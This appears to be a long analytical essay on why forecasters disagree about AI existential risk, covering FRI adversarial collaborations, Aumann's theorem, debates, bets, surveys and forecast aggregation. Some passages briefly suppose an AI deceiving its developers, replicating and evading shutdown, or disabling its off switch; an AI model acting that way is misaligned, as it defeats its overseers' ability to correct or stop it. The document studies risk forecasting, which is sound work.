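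Recruitment affected this survey as well. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 of them, about one in ten, responded. People who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to answer. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme where Field did the project. The published percentages for each profession fit a total of 86 respondents, not 111, which would mean only eight were safety researchers. Their average scores fit a group of seven. The results for safety researchers may therefore largely reflect the views of one small social circle.

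Field suggests that doubt about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to read this literature, and safety researchers learn the terms at work. Field's explanation also doesn't fit FRI's skeptics well, since they had read the arguments and could repeat them. Field also had respondents read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and a neutral article, and found no clear effect on their opinions.

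### People who left and questions they skipped

In the 2022 tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Superforecasters are used to forecasting tournaments, while working researchers have to fit them around a job. By the time the two groups met, everyone had been forecasting for months, and nothing required them to keep posting on the forum.

Dropout can create or hide convergence. Suppose five experts start with these forecasts, while a group of superforecasters stays at 0.5% throughout:

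| | Experts' forecasts | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1%, 2%, 5%, 20%, 40% | 5% |
| End, if nobody changes and the two most worried leave | 1%, 2%, 5% | 2% |
| End, if everyone halves their forecast and the two least worried leave | 2.5%, 10%, 20% | 10% |

If the two most worried of the five experts leave, the experts' median forecast moves towards the superforecasters', although nobody has changed their mind. If all five halve their forecasts but the two least worried leave, the median doubles.

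The remedy is to compare only people who answered both times. In the example where nobody changes their forecast, the three who stay have a median of 2% before and after. In the example where everyone halves their forecast, the median for the three who stay falls from 20% to 10%. Both results are right, but this method can't show how the people who left would have answered, which is a large gap when half the experts leave. In Field's survey, 87 of the 111 respondents reached the last third, which came after the reading. If the reading annoyed some people enough to make them quit, the answers of those who stayed would make it look more persuasive than it was.

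The main problem in 2023 may have been missing answers to the cruxes. It wasn't missing people, since FRI could compare the camps' forecasts of catastrophe at the start and the end. If all 22 people had answered the 33 quick questions and the four longer ones, there would be 814 sets of forecasts, but FRI's check for contradictions covered only 647. If that count includes all 37 questions, about a fifth of the answers are missing. The skeptics were better at meeting deadlines, so the concerned camp probably has more of the gaps. If it had all of them, its median on an average question would come from six or seven people instead of eleven. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public repository of the study's code and data, lists the forecasts by alias, camp and question, so readers can count the missing answers in each camp.

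The median skeptic also worked longer than the median concerned participant, at 80 hours against 31. Both camps had roughly the same opportunity to talk in private, since the fortnightly calls let each person meet at most about four of their eleven opponents one to one. FRI could check whether the skeptics' extra time mattered by testing whether people who worked longer changed their views more than others in their own camp.

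### A better sample

The most useful change would be to recruit the missing combinations of outlook and profession. A project with ten worried and ten doubtful machine-learning researchers, and ten worried and ten doubtful superforecasters, could separate the effects of the two. If doubters in both professions distrusted theoretical arguments, that distrust would seem to go with doubt about AI risk. If superforecasters distrusted them whatever their view of the risk, it would look like a habit of forecasters. Field's results suggest that machine-learning academics are a good group in which to find both kinds of researcher, since their average answers on the main disputes are close to the middle of the scale. Worried superforecasters may be harder to find, and ten recruited after a long search may be rather unusual people.

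Researchers could invite people at random from conference lists and forecasting platforms, and let each side nominate a few of its own advocates. They could ask everyone for a forecast twice, a couple of weeks apart, before any discussion. If a participant says 20% the first time and 26% the second, a five-point fall after the discussion would be weak evidence that the discussion changed their mind. Assigning both camps a fixed amount of reading and paying a bonus for finishing would reduce differences in effort. Including some people with forecasts between 1% and 10% would show whether people in the middle of the range have arguments of their own.

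Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that future projects bring together a smaller group of people who work particularly well together, with more time in person and teams of researchers to help them. This might well produce better arguments and cruxes. It would also make the participants even less typical, so the results would be more useful for learning what the best-prepared opponents can agree on than how most people in either camp would respond.

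## Can honest reasoners hear the same arguments and stay apart?

The two camps might not have come to agree even if FRI had recruited 22 people who were equally able, equally diligent and interested only in the truth. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether such people should end up agreeing, and a theorem from 1976 seems to show that they should.

### Why agreement seems compulsory

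The theorem comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*. It applies to two people who update by Bayes' rule and meet two further conditions:

- They have a *common prior*, which means that they would give the same probabilities if they had the same information.
- Their current probabilities are *common knowledge*. Each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

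Under these conditions their probabilities must be equal, even if they have seen quite different evidence.

*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) explains why two people with a common prior can't have common knowledge that their estimates differ. Suppose John and Mary both see a car speed away, and it is common knowledge that John estimates its age at six years and Mary at three. In every situation where these two estimates are common knowledge, John has some good reason to say six, such as a clear view or a lot of knowledge about cars. Someone who knew only that one of these situations held should therefore say six as well. By the same reasoning about Mary, that person should say three. With a common prior there is only one right answer, so the two estimates can't differ.

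In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed how people could get to this point. If the number of possibilities is finite, people only need to take turns announcing their estimates, without giving reasons. Suppose someone draws a card numbered from 1 to 9, and John and Mary want to know whether it is a 3 or a 4. John learns whether it is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and Mary learns whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows how the other's groups are divided. The card is the 1, so John says "one in three" and Mary says "one in two". John then repeats "one in three". If his group had been 4–6, he would have known from Mary's answer that the card was the 4, and he would have said 100%. Mary therefore rules out the 4 and changes her answer to one in three.

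Mary changed her estimate because John kept his. On this view, a skeptic who still says 0.1% after hearing 25% reveals something about how strong their reasons are, and so does a concerned participant who stays at 25%. Mary also shouldn't be able to predict whether John's next estimate will be above or below the one she has just given. If she can, John isn't fully using what she told him. In 2023, any skeptic could have predicted that a concerned participant's next forecast would be higher than the skeptic's own.

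Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that most disagreement is dishonest. They mean that people break standards they apply to others and fail to notice because they deceive themselves, not that people lie. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leaders of their field. People readily criticise such self-flattery in others, but believing that one reasons better than one's opponents is enough to keep a disagreement going indefinitely. This is plausible, though the surveys measured vanity about careers, and using vanity to explain disputes about facts is a further step.

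### Where the premises give way

The common prior is the most important assumption in Aumann's agreement theorem, and Cowen and Hanson agree that the theorem fails without it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the assumption problematic. It looks especially weak in the dispute over AI, because one person starts from the long survival of humanity, another starts from the mammals that humans wiped out, and there is no record of past superintelligences to show which starting point is better.

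Cowen and Hanson have a good reply to this. If a skeptic would have had the other camp's prior after a different education or with different friends, it is odd to trust their current prior just because it is theirs. Another problem with accepting every prior is that almost any belief becomes reasonable. Most people probably think some priors are better than others but can't say exactly where the limits are.

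Different priors also can't explain all of FRI's results. Ideal reasoners who differ only in their priors know in advance what the others will think, so their disagreements never surprise them. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else would be. Karger and colleagues write that the lack of convergence would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were people with limited reasoning ability looking for confirmation on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

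Common knowledge is also hard to achieve. As Bostrom and colleagues note, each person must know the other's estimate and also know that the other is rational. Some participants in 2023 thought that the opposing camp had its facts wrong, which is enough to violate this condition. Cowen and Hanson answer that approximate common knowledge is sufficient, because a small doubt about the other person justifies only a small difference in estimates.

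But a difference that is small in percentage points can still be very large as a ratio, so this answer puts more pressure on the skeptics. A concerned participant could give 0.12% and 40% each a 50% chance of being the right forecast and would still say 20%. A skeptic at 0.12% can give 20% at most a 0.6% chance of being the right forecast. Only the concerned participants could therefore take their opponents very seriously without giving up their position.

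Another common reply is that much expertise can't be put into words. Someone who has trained AI models for years may have a sense of how they go wrong that they can't convey in a forum post, and a forecaster may have a similar sense of which alarming predictions will turn out wrong. That could explain why eight weeks of discussion achieved so little. But the theorem doesn't require people to convey their reasons, and neither player in the card game did. If a forecast draws on knowledge that its author can't express, other people have more reason to pay attention to it, provided they know how good that knowledge is. A hospital can check a doctor's hunches against what happens to the patients. Nobody can do this for hunches about extinction, so each camp had to guess how much to trust the other's experience.

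### Should equals meet in the middle?

Philosophers have a version of this debate that doesn't rely on Aumann's conditions. They call two people *epistemic peers* if, before the dispute came up, each would have expected the two of them to be right about such questions equally often.

David Christensen imagines two friends who work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. They are equally good at this, but one gets $43 and the other $45. He thinks both should become much less confident, since each is equally likely to have made the mistake. Adam Elga defends a similar position, often called the *equal weight view*. Thomas Kelly objects that the bill itself is still evidence. If the friend who got $43 did the sum correctly, the figures on the bill support $43, and that friend has less reason to revise their answer than the one who made the mistake.

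Kelly may well be right about which friend is more reasonable, but his view gives the friends little guidance, because each feels like the one who got it right. The equal weight view is also awkward for its supporters, who by its own standard should be less sure of it because able philosophers reject it.

Its supporters also allow exceptions. If one friend says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, Christensen thinks the other can keep their own answer. Elga points out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, so they have no reason to regard each other as peers on the subject.

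Participants in the AI dispute might want to invoke either exception. Wesley, a concerned participant, could not see how anyone arrived at an estimate of one in a thousand, and the camps disagreed about which kinds of argument to trust as well as about the answer. But anyone can escape the pressure to compromise by deciding that an opponent is not a peer, so doing this fairly requires a reason that doesn't depend on the disputed conclusion. Skeptics could not easily cite poor forecasting skill, because several of the concerned participants had strong public records on short-range questions. Concerned participants could cite a lack of technical expertise among the skeptics, though this would be fairer to some skeptics than to others.

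Even people who wanted to compromise would have to choose how to average 0.12% and 20%. The arithmetic mean is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 1.7%.

### Identical updating can widen the gap

Two people can also respond to evidence in the same way and end up further apart in percentage points. Suppose both learn something that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, so both double their odds. A skeptic at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, which become 2 to 999, or 0.2%. A concerned participant at 25% has odds of 1 to 3, which become 2 to 3, or 40%.

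| Both multiply their odds by | Skeptic | Concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.05% | 14.3% | 14.2 |
| 1 (no new evidence) | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 40% | 39.8 |
| 55 | 5.2% | 94.8% | 89.6 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.7% | 49.7 |

More alarming evidence would widen the gap until both had multiplied their odds by about 55, and would then narrow it. Reassuring evidence would narrow it from the start.

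In 2023, the concerned camp's median fell from 25% to 20%, which reduced the odds by a quarter. If the median skeptic had also reduced their odds by a quarter, from 0.1% to 0.075%, the gap would have narrowed to 19.9 points, which is what FRI found. The narrower gap in points is therefore no evidence that either side had persuaded the other.

### The same news, opposite directions

These calculations assume that both people agree on how strongly the evidence points towards catastrophe. If they do, their beliefs must at least move in the same direction. In 2014 the cognitive scientists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed that rational people's beliefs can move in opposite directions if the meaning of the evidence depends on a third factor they disagree about.

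Suppose safety testers might catch a leading AI system deceiving its developers. John and Mary agree that the risk of catastrophe would then depend on whether developers take warnings seriously:

| | Testers catch it | Testers don't |
|---|---|---|
| Developers heed warnings | 5% | 15% |
| Developers ignore warnings | 40% | 20% |

They also agree that the testers have an even chance of catching it, whether or not the developers heed warnings. John is 90% sure that the developers do, so his forecast is 12% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30%). Mary thinks there is only a 10% chance that they do, so hers is 28% (0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30%). Then the testers catch the system. John's forecast falls to 8.5% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%), and Mary's rises to 36.5% (0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 40%). Neither has made a mistake, and the gap has grown from 16 to 28 percentage points.

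In this example, John and Mary still need good reasons to differ about developers. If they formed those opinions from evidence they could share, Aumann's argument applies to that disagreement instead.

A very similar split occurred in 2023 over the METR question on replication and shutdown evasion. A yes would have raised Xander's forecast from 35% to 45%, because it would have meant that powerful AI was closer than expected. Zoe would have been slightly less worried, because a yes would have shown that testers were doing their job well. Riley saw both effects and wrote, "I don't know how it all washes out." All three belonged to the concerned camp, so this kind of polarisation can divide people who largely share an outlook.

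### Testing the idea on the 2023 forecasts

If the camps differed only in their priors, they would agree about what each possible event would mean. The forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues published allow a rough check. Dividing the odds of catastrophe after a yes by the odds after a no gives a ratio that doesn't depend on the prior, so two people who interpret an event in the same way should have the same ratio. These are the ratios calculated from each camp's median forecasts:

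| Event by 2030 | Time per forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 10 minutes | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 10 minutes | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Testers find that AI can replicate and evade shutdown | 10 minutes | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| The same | 1 hour | 10 | 1.1 |
| AI causes two escalating disasters | 10 minutes | 3.2 | 1.9 |
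| The same | 1 hour | 13 | 0.7 |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 10 minutes | 1 | 0.07 |

The two camps' quick answers about alarming events fit the idea of different priors surprisingly well. Such events would have made both camps more worried, by similar factors, although their forecasts were hundreds of times apart. Their answers about solving alignment don't fit at all, since a solution mattered only to the concerned camp.

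The longer forecasts, in which the skeptics would have reacted far more strongly than the concerned participants, don't fit either. A third factor could explain this. A skeptic would learn from two AI disasters that AI is much more dangerous than they had thought. Someone who already believed that might mainly learn that the danger becomes visible early, while people can still respond. So the two camps could honestly draw opposite lessons from the same disasters.

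Medians from such small camps are noisy, so any single row is weak evidence. But the overall pattern suggests that the camps disagreed about more than their starting points, and that an hour of thought revealed differences that ten minutes had not.

The lack of movement over the eight weeks can be reconciled with honesty, because many of the participants knew roughly what the other camp believed before they started. A Bayesian who has already taken an argument into account learns nothing from hearing it again. By Aumann's reasoning, their initial disagreement is what needs explaining.

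The differences among the skeptics are the hardest to explain as honest disagreement. Most of them were superforecasters, and all had the same reading list. They had much less excuse than the opposing camps for discounting each other's judgment, yet their final forecasts ranged from one in a million to 2%. Different priors could produce that range, but a forecaster who respects colleagues at 1% or 2% needs a very good reason to stay at one in a million. The skeptic who chose that figure admitted to having very little logic behind it, so the lowest forecasts may not have been carefully considered beliefs.

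## Debates and joint statements that use other formats

FRI judged its projects largely by whether the two camps' probabilities converged, which they hardly did. People who disagree about AI have also debated in chatrooms, bet on each other's predictions, written a joint statement and argued in front of an audience. Any of these can be useful even if nobody changes their estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

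### The chatroom debates of 2021

In the autumn of 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated the researchers Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano in a series of typed conversations. The edited logs are in Bensinger's *2021 MIRI Conversations*. Yudkowsky began his first conversation with Ngo by introducing himself as someone who thought alignment was "really actually quite extremely difficult". Ngo and Christiano also took the problem seriously, so the debaters disagreed less than FRI's camps did.

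Much of Ngo and Yudkowsky's discussion was about how to reason about AI. According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Yudkowsky defended recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly improves itself) and consequentialism (choosing actions for their results) as abstractions that apply to the real world. Ngo thought they were wrong, or at least much messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed. Two years later, FRI's camps had a similar dispute over how far to trust theory, so this disagreement also occurs among people who work on AI risk.

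Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected sudden leaps. On 3 November, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a new program that learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames, and suggested it might falsify Christiano's view. By one estimate, the best comparable program would have needed about four times as much play. The two argued at length about whether this was evidence against Christiano's view. Christiano guessed that earlier programs had improved fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so he did not find another fourfold improvement shocking. He also pointed out that few people had been working on the problem. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view had to "defy or excuse" the result, and complained that Christiano rarely said which concrete events would fit his view and which would not.

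Neither man had given odds on such a result beforehand, so it could not settle much. If Christiano would have given it a 10% chance, it is only mild evidence against him, and only if Yudkowsky would have given it a higher chance. The argument did reveal that Christiano's view depends, as he agreed, on the assumption that world-changing AI will come from a crowded, well-funded field and not a neglected one. Christiano also offered to state predictions in advance.

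### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records Paul Christiano's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecasts of whether an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025, under the usual time limits. The AI had to be built before the Olympiad in question. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. They bet credibility rather than money, and Christiano measured it in bits, where one bit is a factor of two.

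If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability that Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because his probability for that outcome was 92%, only 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. An outsider who had trusted them equally would then give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight if an AI won gold, or Christiano about 52% if none did. Christiano added that it would be reasonable to update much less, since neither had thought carefully about the question.

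He also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. If an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, he would raise both probabilities by less.

That is roughly what happened. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Neither solved the sixth, which was the hardest that year under Christiano's rules. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own. On the prediction site Manifold, the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* could resolve as yes only if Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged success. It resolved as yes on 9 December, and according to a comment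 under the original post, Christiano confirmed the result.

People still disagreed about what the medal showed. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but that year it had one, so the gold was partly luck. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) takes the result more seriously, because both companies used general-purpose language models without tools, and because prediction markets had put a low probability on gold that year. Both could be right, because a medal can be weak evidence about mathematical ability and better evidence about the methods behind it.

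The bet produced a public, dated result showing which of two named people had made the better forecast, which FRI's cruxes have not yet done. But it yielded only one bit of information after four years. Christiano wanted a larger set of bets, including some on events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but they couldn't find any clean disagreements that would resolve "before the end of days".

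When they discussed economic growth, Christiano gave a 25% chance that automation would make the economy grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky thought that such growth before the end of the world was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. But Christiano noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win a bet on this before 2045 unless the world was about to end. Anyone who bets on catastrophe has this problem, so bets are better suited to disagreements about the years before a catastrophe.

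### Common ground between two rival scenarios

In November 2025 the magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025). Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had argued that AI will change the world gradually, while their co-authors Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had written *AI 2027*. The sixth author, Nicholas Carlini, brought the two teams together and wrote the first draft from conversations with the others, who then rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

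The project grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, hosted by the think tank CSET. Kapoor, Larsen and Carlini had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The joint text therefore lists eleven points of agreement, though it also mentions many of the remaining disputes. It uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper.

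| Subject | What both teams accept | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI may beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much the scores reveal about real work |
| Reliability | In 2029, AI may still fail at tasks such as booking a flight | Whether this takes about ten years to fix or much longer |
| Strong AGI | It will probably not arrive before 2029 | Whether companies can develop it in the lab, without slow feedback from the world |
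| Alignment | It is unsolved, so people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would hold against superhuman AI |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, all later than their April medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Since both teams expected AI to do well on benchmarks, results such as the saturation of FrontierMath in 2026 don't favour either team.

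Both teams also agreed that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within ten years, Narayanan and Kapoor's view will have failed or stopped being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor had also conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which would be an earlier warning. Few of FRI's participants named an event that would count so clearly against their position. People could still dispute whether strong AGI had arrived, because Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as a property of an AI system together with its environment. Someone could claim that a very capable system doesn't qualify until the rest of society has adapted to it.

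The two teams disagree about the future of AI but agree on several policies. Both want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and public information about AI companies' progress. They agree that AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous. Even the team that expects AI to become very dangerous agrees that its spread through the economy is generally good.

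But the joint text proposes policies that make sense in either future. An audit is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the risk is small, while a long halt to AI development would be so expensive that only a large risk could justify it. The text neither proposes nor rejects such a halt, and it gives no probabilities of catastrophe. It shows that people can cooperate on many policies without settling their dispute, but it doesn't say what they would do about a measure that only one team's forecasts could justify.

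### What podcast guests disagree about

Unlike the participants in these debates, the people compared in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) had never agreed to argue with each other. The version revised in September 2026 used AI models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and 2026. Two models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, and a third combined the results. The analysis found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk.

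The models then compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. For these pairs, the models looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two people settled everything else. If people disputed every type of premise equally often, the two columns below would match.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
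|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI would improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a large number of good AIs could make it possible to recover from a catastrophic failure. Optimists tended to see AI as something people design and can therefore control, while pessimists expected it to develop abilities and goals that nobody had planned. The remaining disagreements were about definitions.

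According to the abstract of an earlier version, there was no significant disagreement on moral values. The revised figures support a weaker claim, because values account for about one in nine root disagreements. The speakers also left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but extracting an argument is easier than judging where two people who never debated would disagree.

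The podcast guests are a useful check on FRI's results because nobody selected them for having extreme forecasts. As Koçak and colleagues note, both studies suggest that the dispute is mainly about how AI will behave and develop. But the podcast analysis can't show how much any of these disagreements affects a person's estimate of the risk, whereas FRI asked people how far their forecasts would move. A dispute about causes can still involve values, since people's hopes and loyalties may influence which causal claims they find plausible.

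### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed the arguments for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event.

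In both surveys, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming nobody did much to impede its development. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, but 29 gave a higher answer the second time and six gave a lower one.

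| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had no previous familiarity. The decline among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be due to chance. The rest of the pattern is clearer and helps explain why FRI's discussions had so little effect on skeptics who already knew the arguments.

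The survey measured familiarity, and somebody can know an argument well without having taken a side, so the result doesn't show that less committed people moved more. *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested whether conversations with AI could weaken belief in conspiracy theories, is also inconclusive on this point. The effect was somewhat smaller for beliefs that people considered very important to their worldview, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.112). People who already knew the counterarguments changed their beliefs substantially, unlike most of the well-informed people at Harvard. This may be because persuaded participants most often cited factual arguments, whereas disputes about AI risk are less often about current facts.

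Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to attend and may have felt pressure to report more worry after hearing a case for it. The survey also had no comparison group, and one of its authors was the speaker. Its lowest range was "under 5%", so all of FRI's skeptics would have given the same answer at the start and end of the 2023 project, even the one whose forecast rose a hundredfold. The survey shows that an hour of argument can change the views of an interested audience, but it does not show whether those views became more accurate or how long the change lasted.

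### Using AI to organise a collaboration

Barbara Mellers, who arbitrated the Linda study, has since tried using AI to help organise an adversarial collaboration. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, examines a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The two camps disagreed about whether the error grows when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewer lives. Language models extracted each camp's claims, identified the central disagreements and proposed experiments. The researchers refined the proposals into two preregistered experiments that varied both the minority in the display and the community the participants came from.

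People overestimated the minority's share, even more so when the group was also a minority in their own community. The two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the data. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues did not compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so nobody knows how much the AI contributed. Good experiments might have produced the same convergence whoever designed them.

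Language models should be able to do this organising work for AI risk too. FRI's researchers may have missed the best cruxes. A model could help find them by comparing each participant's arguments with those of every opponent, as Koçak's models did with the podcast guests, and suggesting questions on which a particular pair disagrees.

The experiments are harder to transfer. A model might help Eve and Wesley design a test of whether an AI with a limited goal disables its off switch, and both could record their predictions. But if the AI left the switch alone, Wesley could reasonably reply that a more capable system might behave differently. Researchers can directly measure how people respond to a display, as in the dispute over minority faces, but the dispute over AI risk is mostly about systems that nobody has built.

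Mellers, Yuan and colleagues also hope that an AI can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. That would be difficult in a debate about whether AI is dangerous. People who worry about deceptive AI have reason to distrust an AI's summaries, and skeptics may suspect that it was trained to take its developers' view of the risks. Using models from several companies would help a little, but it would help more to let each camp correct the summary of its own position before anyone relies on it.

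## How to represent two camps in a quantitative risk model

A government comparing AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war, or an insurer adding up its exposure, needs an estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. It can't wait for the two camps to agree, because their medians were still 0.12% and 20% after eight weeks of argument. The modeller has to either combine these numbers or work with both, and the choice can change the resulting recommendation.

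### Two kinds of average

The plain average of the medians is 10.1%. The other common rule, the geometric mean of the odds, gives 1.7%.

The plain average is right for someone who thinks one camp has the correct figure but has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of one expert who says 10%, another who says 1%, and a reader who can't tell which to trust. For the two camps, if a coin toss decided which was right, the chance of catastrophe would be 10.1%.

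The geometric mean makes more sense if both camps are making noisy estimates of the same risk, and each estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Moving to 1.7% would take equally strong evidence for both camps, because each would change its odds by a factor of about 14. Moving to 10.1% would require the concerned participants to cut their odds by a little more than half and the skeptics to multiply theirs by 93.

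The plain average is also more sensitive to the most worried participants, and the geometric mean to the least worried. If the most worried participant had finished at 20% instead of 55%, the plain average of all 22 forecasts would be 1.6 percentage points lower. If the least worried had finished at one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the plain average would hardly change, but the geometric mean would rise by more than a third. A single forecast of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts are. People do give such answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers from 1,321 AI researchers ran from 0% to 70%, so about one in twenty must have answered 0% or very close to it. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

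Each rule also has a mathematical defect. The plain average depends on whether the modeller updates the estimates before or after averaging them. If both camps see evidence that doubles the odds of catastrophe, updating first gives 16.8% and averaging first gives 18.3%. The geometric mean gives 3.35% in either order, and *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains that the order never matters if the weights add up to one. But the geometric mean, unlike the plain average, can change with how finely the modeller divides up the possible outcomes. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula can avoid both problems.

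It also mentions some statisticians' reply that a pooled probability isn't any individual's belief and so needn't behave like one. That is fair, but it also means that nobody in particular endorses the number. A typical skeptic would consider 1.7% about fourteen times too high, and a typical concerned participant about twelve times too low.

### Average the results, not the steps

Most risk models multiply a series of conditional probabilities, and here the order of the work matters. Suppose the first step is that AI becomes the dominant power by 2100, and the second is that it then causes an existential catastrophe. These invented figures reproduce the two medians:

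| | Step 1 | Step 2, if step 1 happens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 4% | 3% | 0.12% |
| Plain average | 27% | 21.5% | 10.1% |

A modeller who averages the two camps' answers at each step and then multiplies gets 27% × 21.5%, or 5.8%. This is a little over half of the 10.1% that comes from multiplying within each camp first and then averaging. The lower figure is the average forecast of four people, one from each camp and two who mix the camps' answers. One of these two accepts the concerned camp's 50% and the skeptics' 3%, and the other accepts the skeptics' 4% and the concerned camp's 40%. Neither camp holds these mixed views, and in reality someone who gives a high answer at the first step tends to give a high answer at the second.

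The modeller can keep the steps separate by changing the camps' weights between them. The concerned camp thought AI was much more likely to become dominant than the skeptics did, so if that happens, the concerned camp should have 93% of the weight at the second step (50 ÷ 54). The average for that step is then 37.3%, and 27% × 37.3% is 10.1% again. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) makes the general point that two events can be independent according to every expert but dependent in the plain average of their views.

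The error grows with the number of steps. In the skeptics' five-step chain, one camp assigns 72% to each step and the other assigns 25%. Averaging the two camps' final probabilities gives 9.7%, but averaging their probabilities at each step and then multiplying gives only 2.7%.

Geometric averaging has the same problem. With the figures in the table, it gives 1.7% if the model has only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe. It gives 1.9% if the modeller splits "no catastrophe" by whether AI becomes dominant, and 2.1% if the modeller pools each step separately and then multiplies the results.

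### Keeping both answers

The simplest alternative is to run the model twice and publish a separate result for each camp. Readers can then see how much the results depend on the dispute. But this leaves the choice of weights to whoever has to act on the results. They will either weigh the camps privately or pick the result that suits them, perhaps without explaining why.

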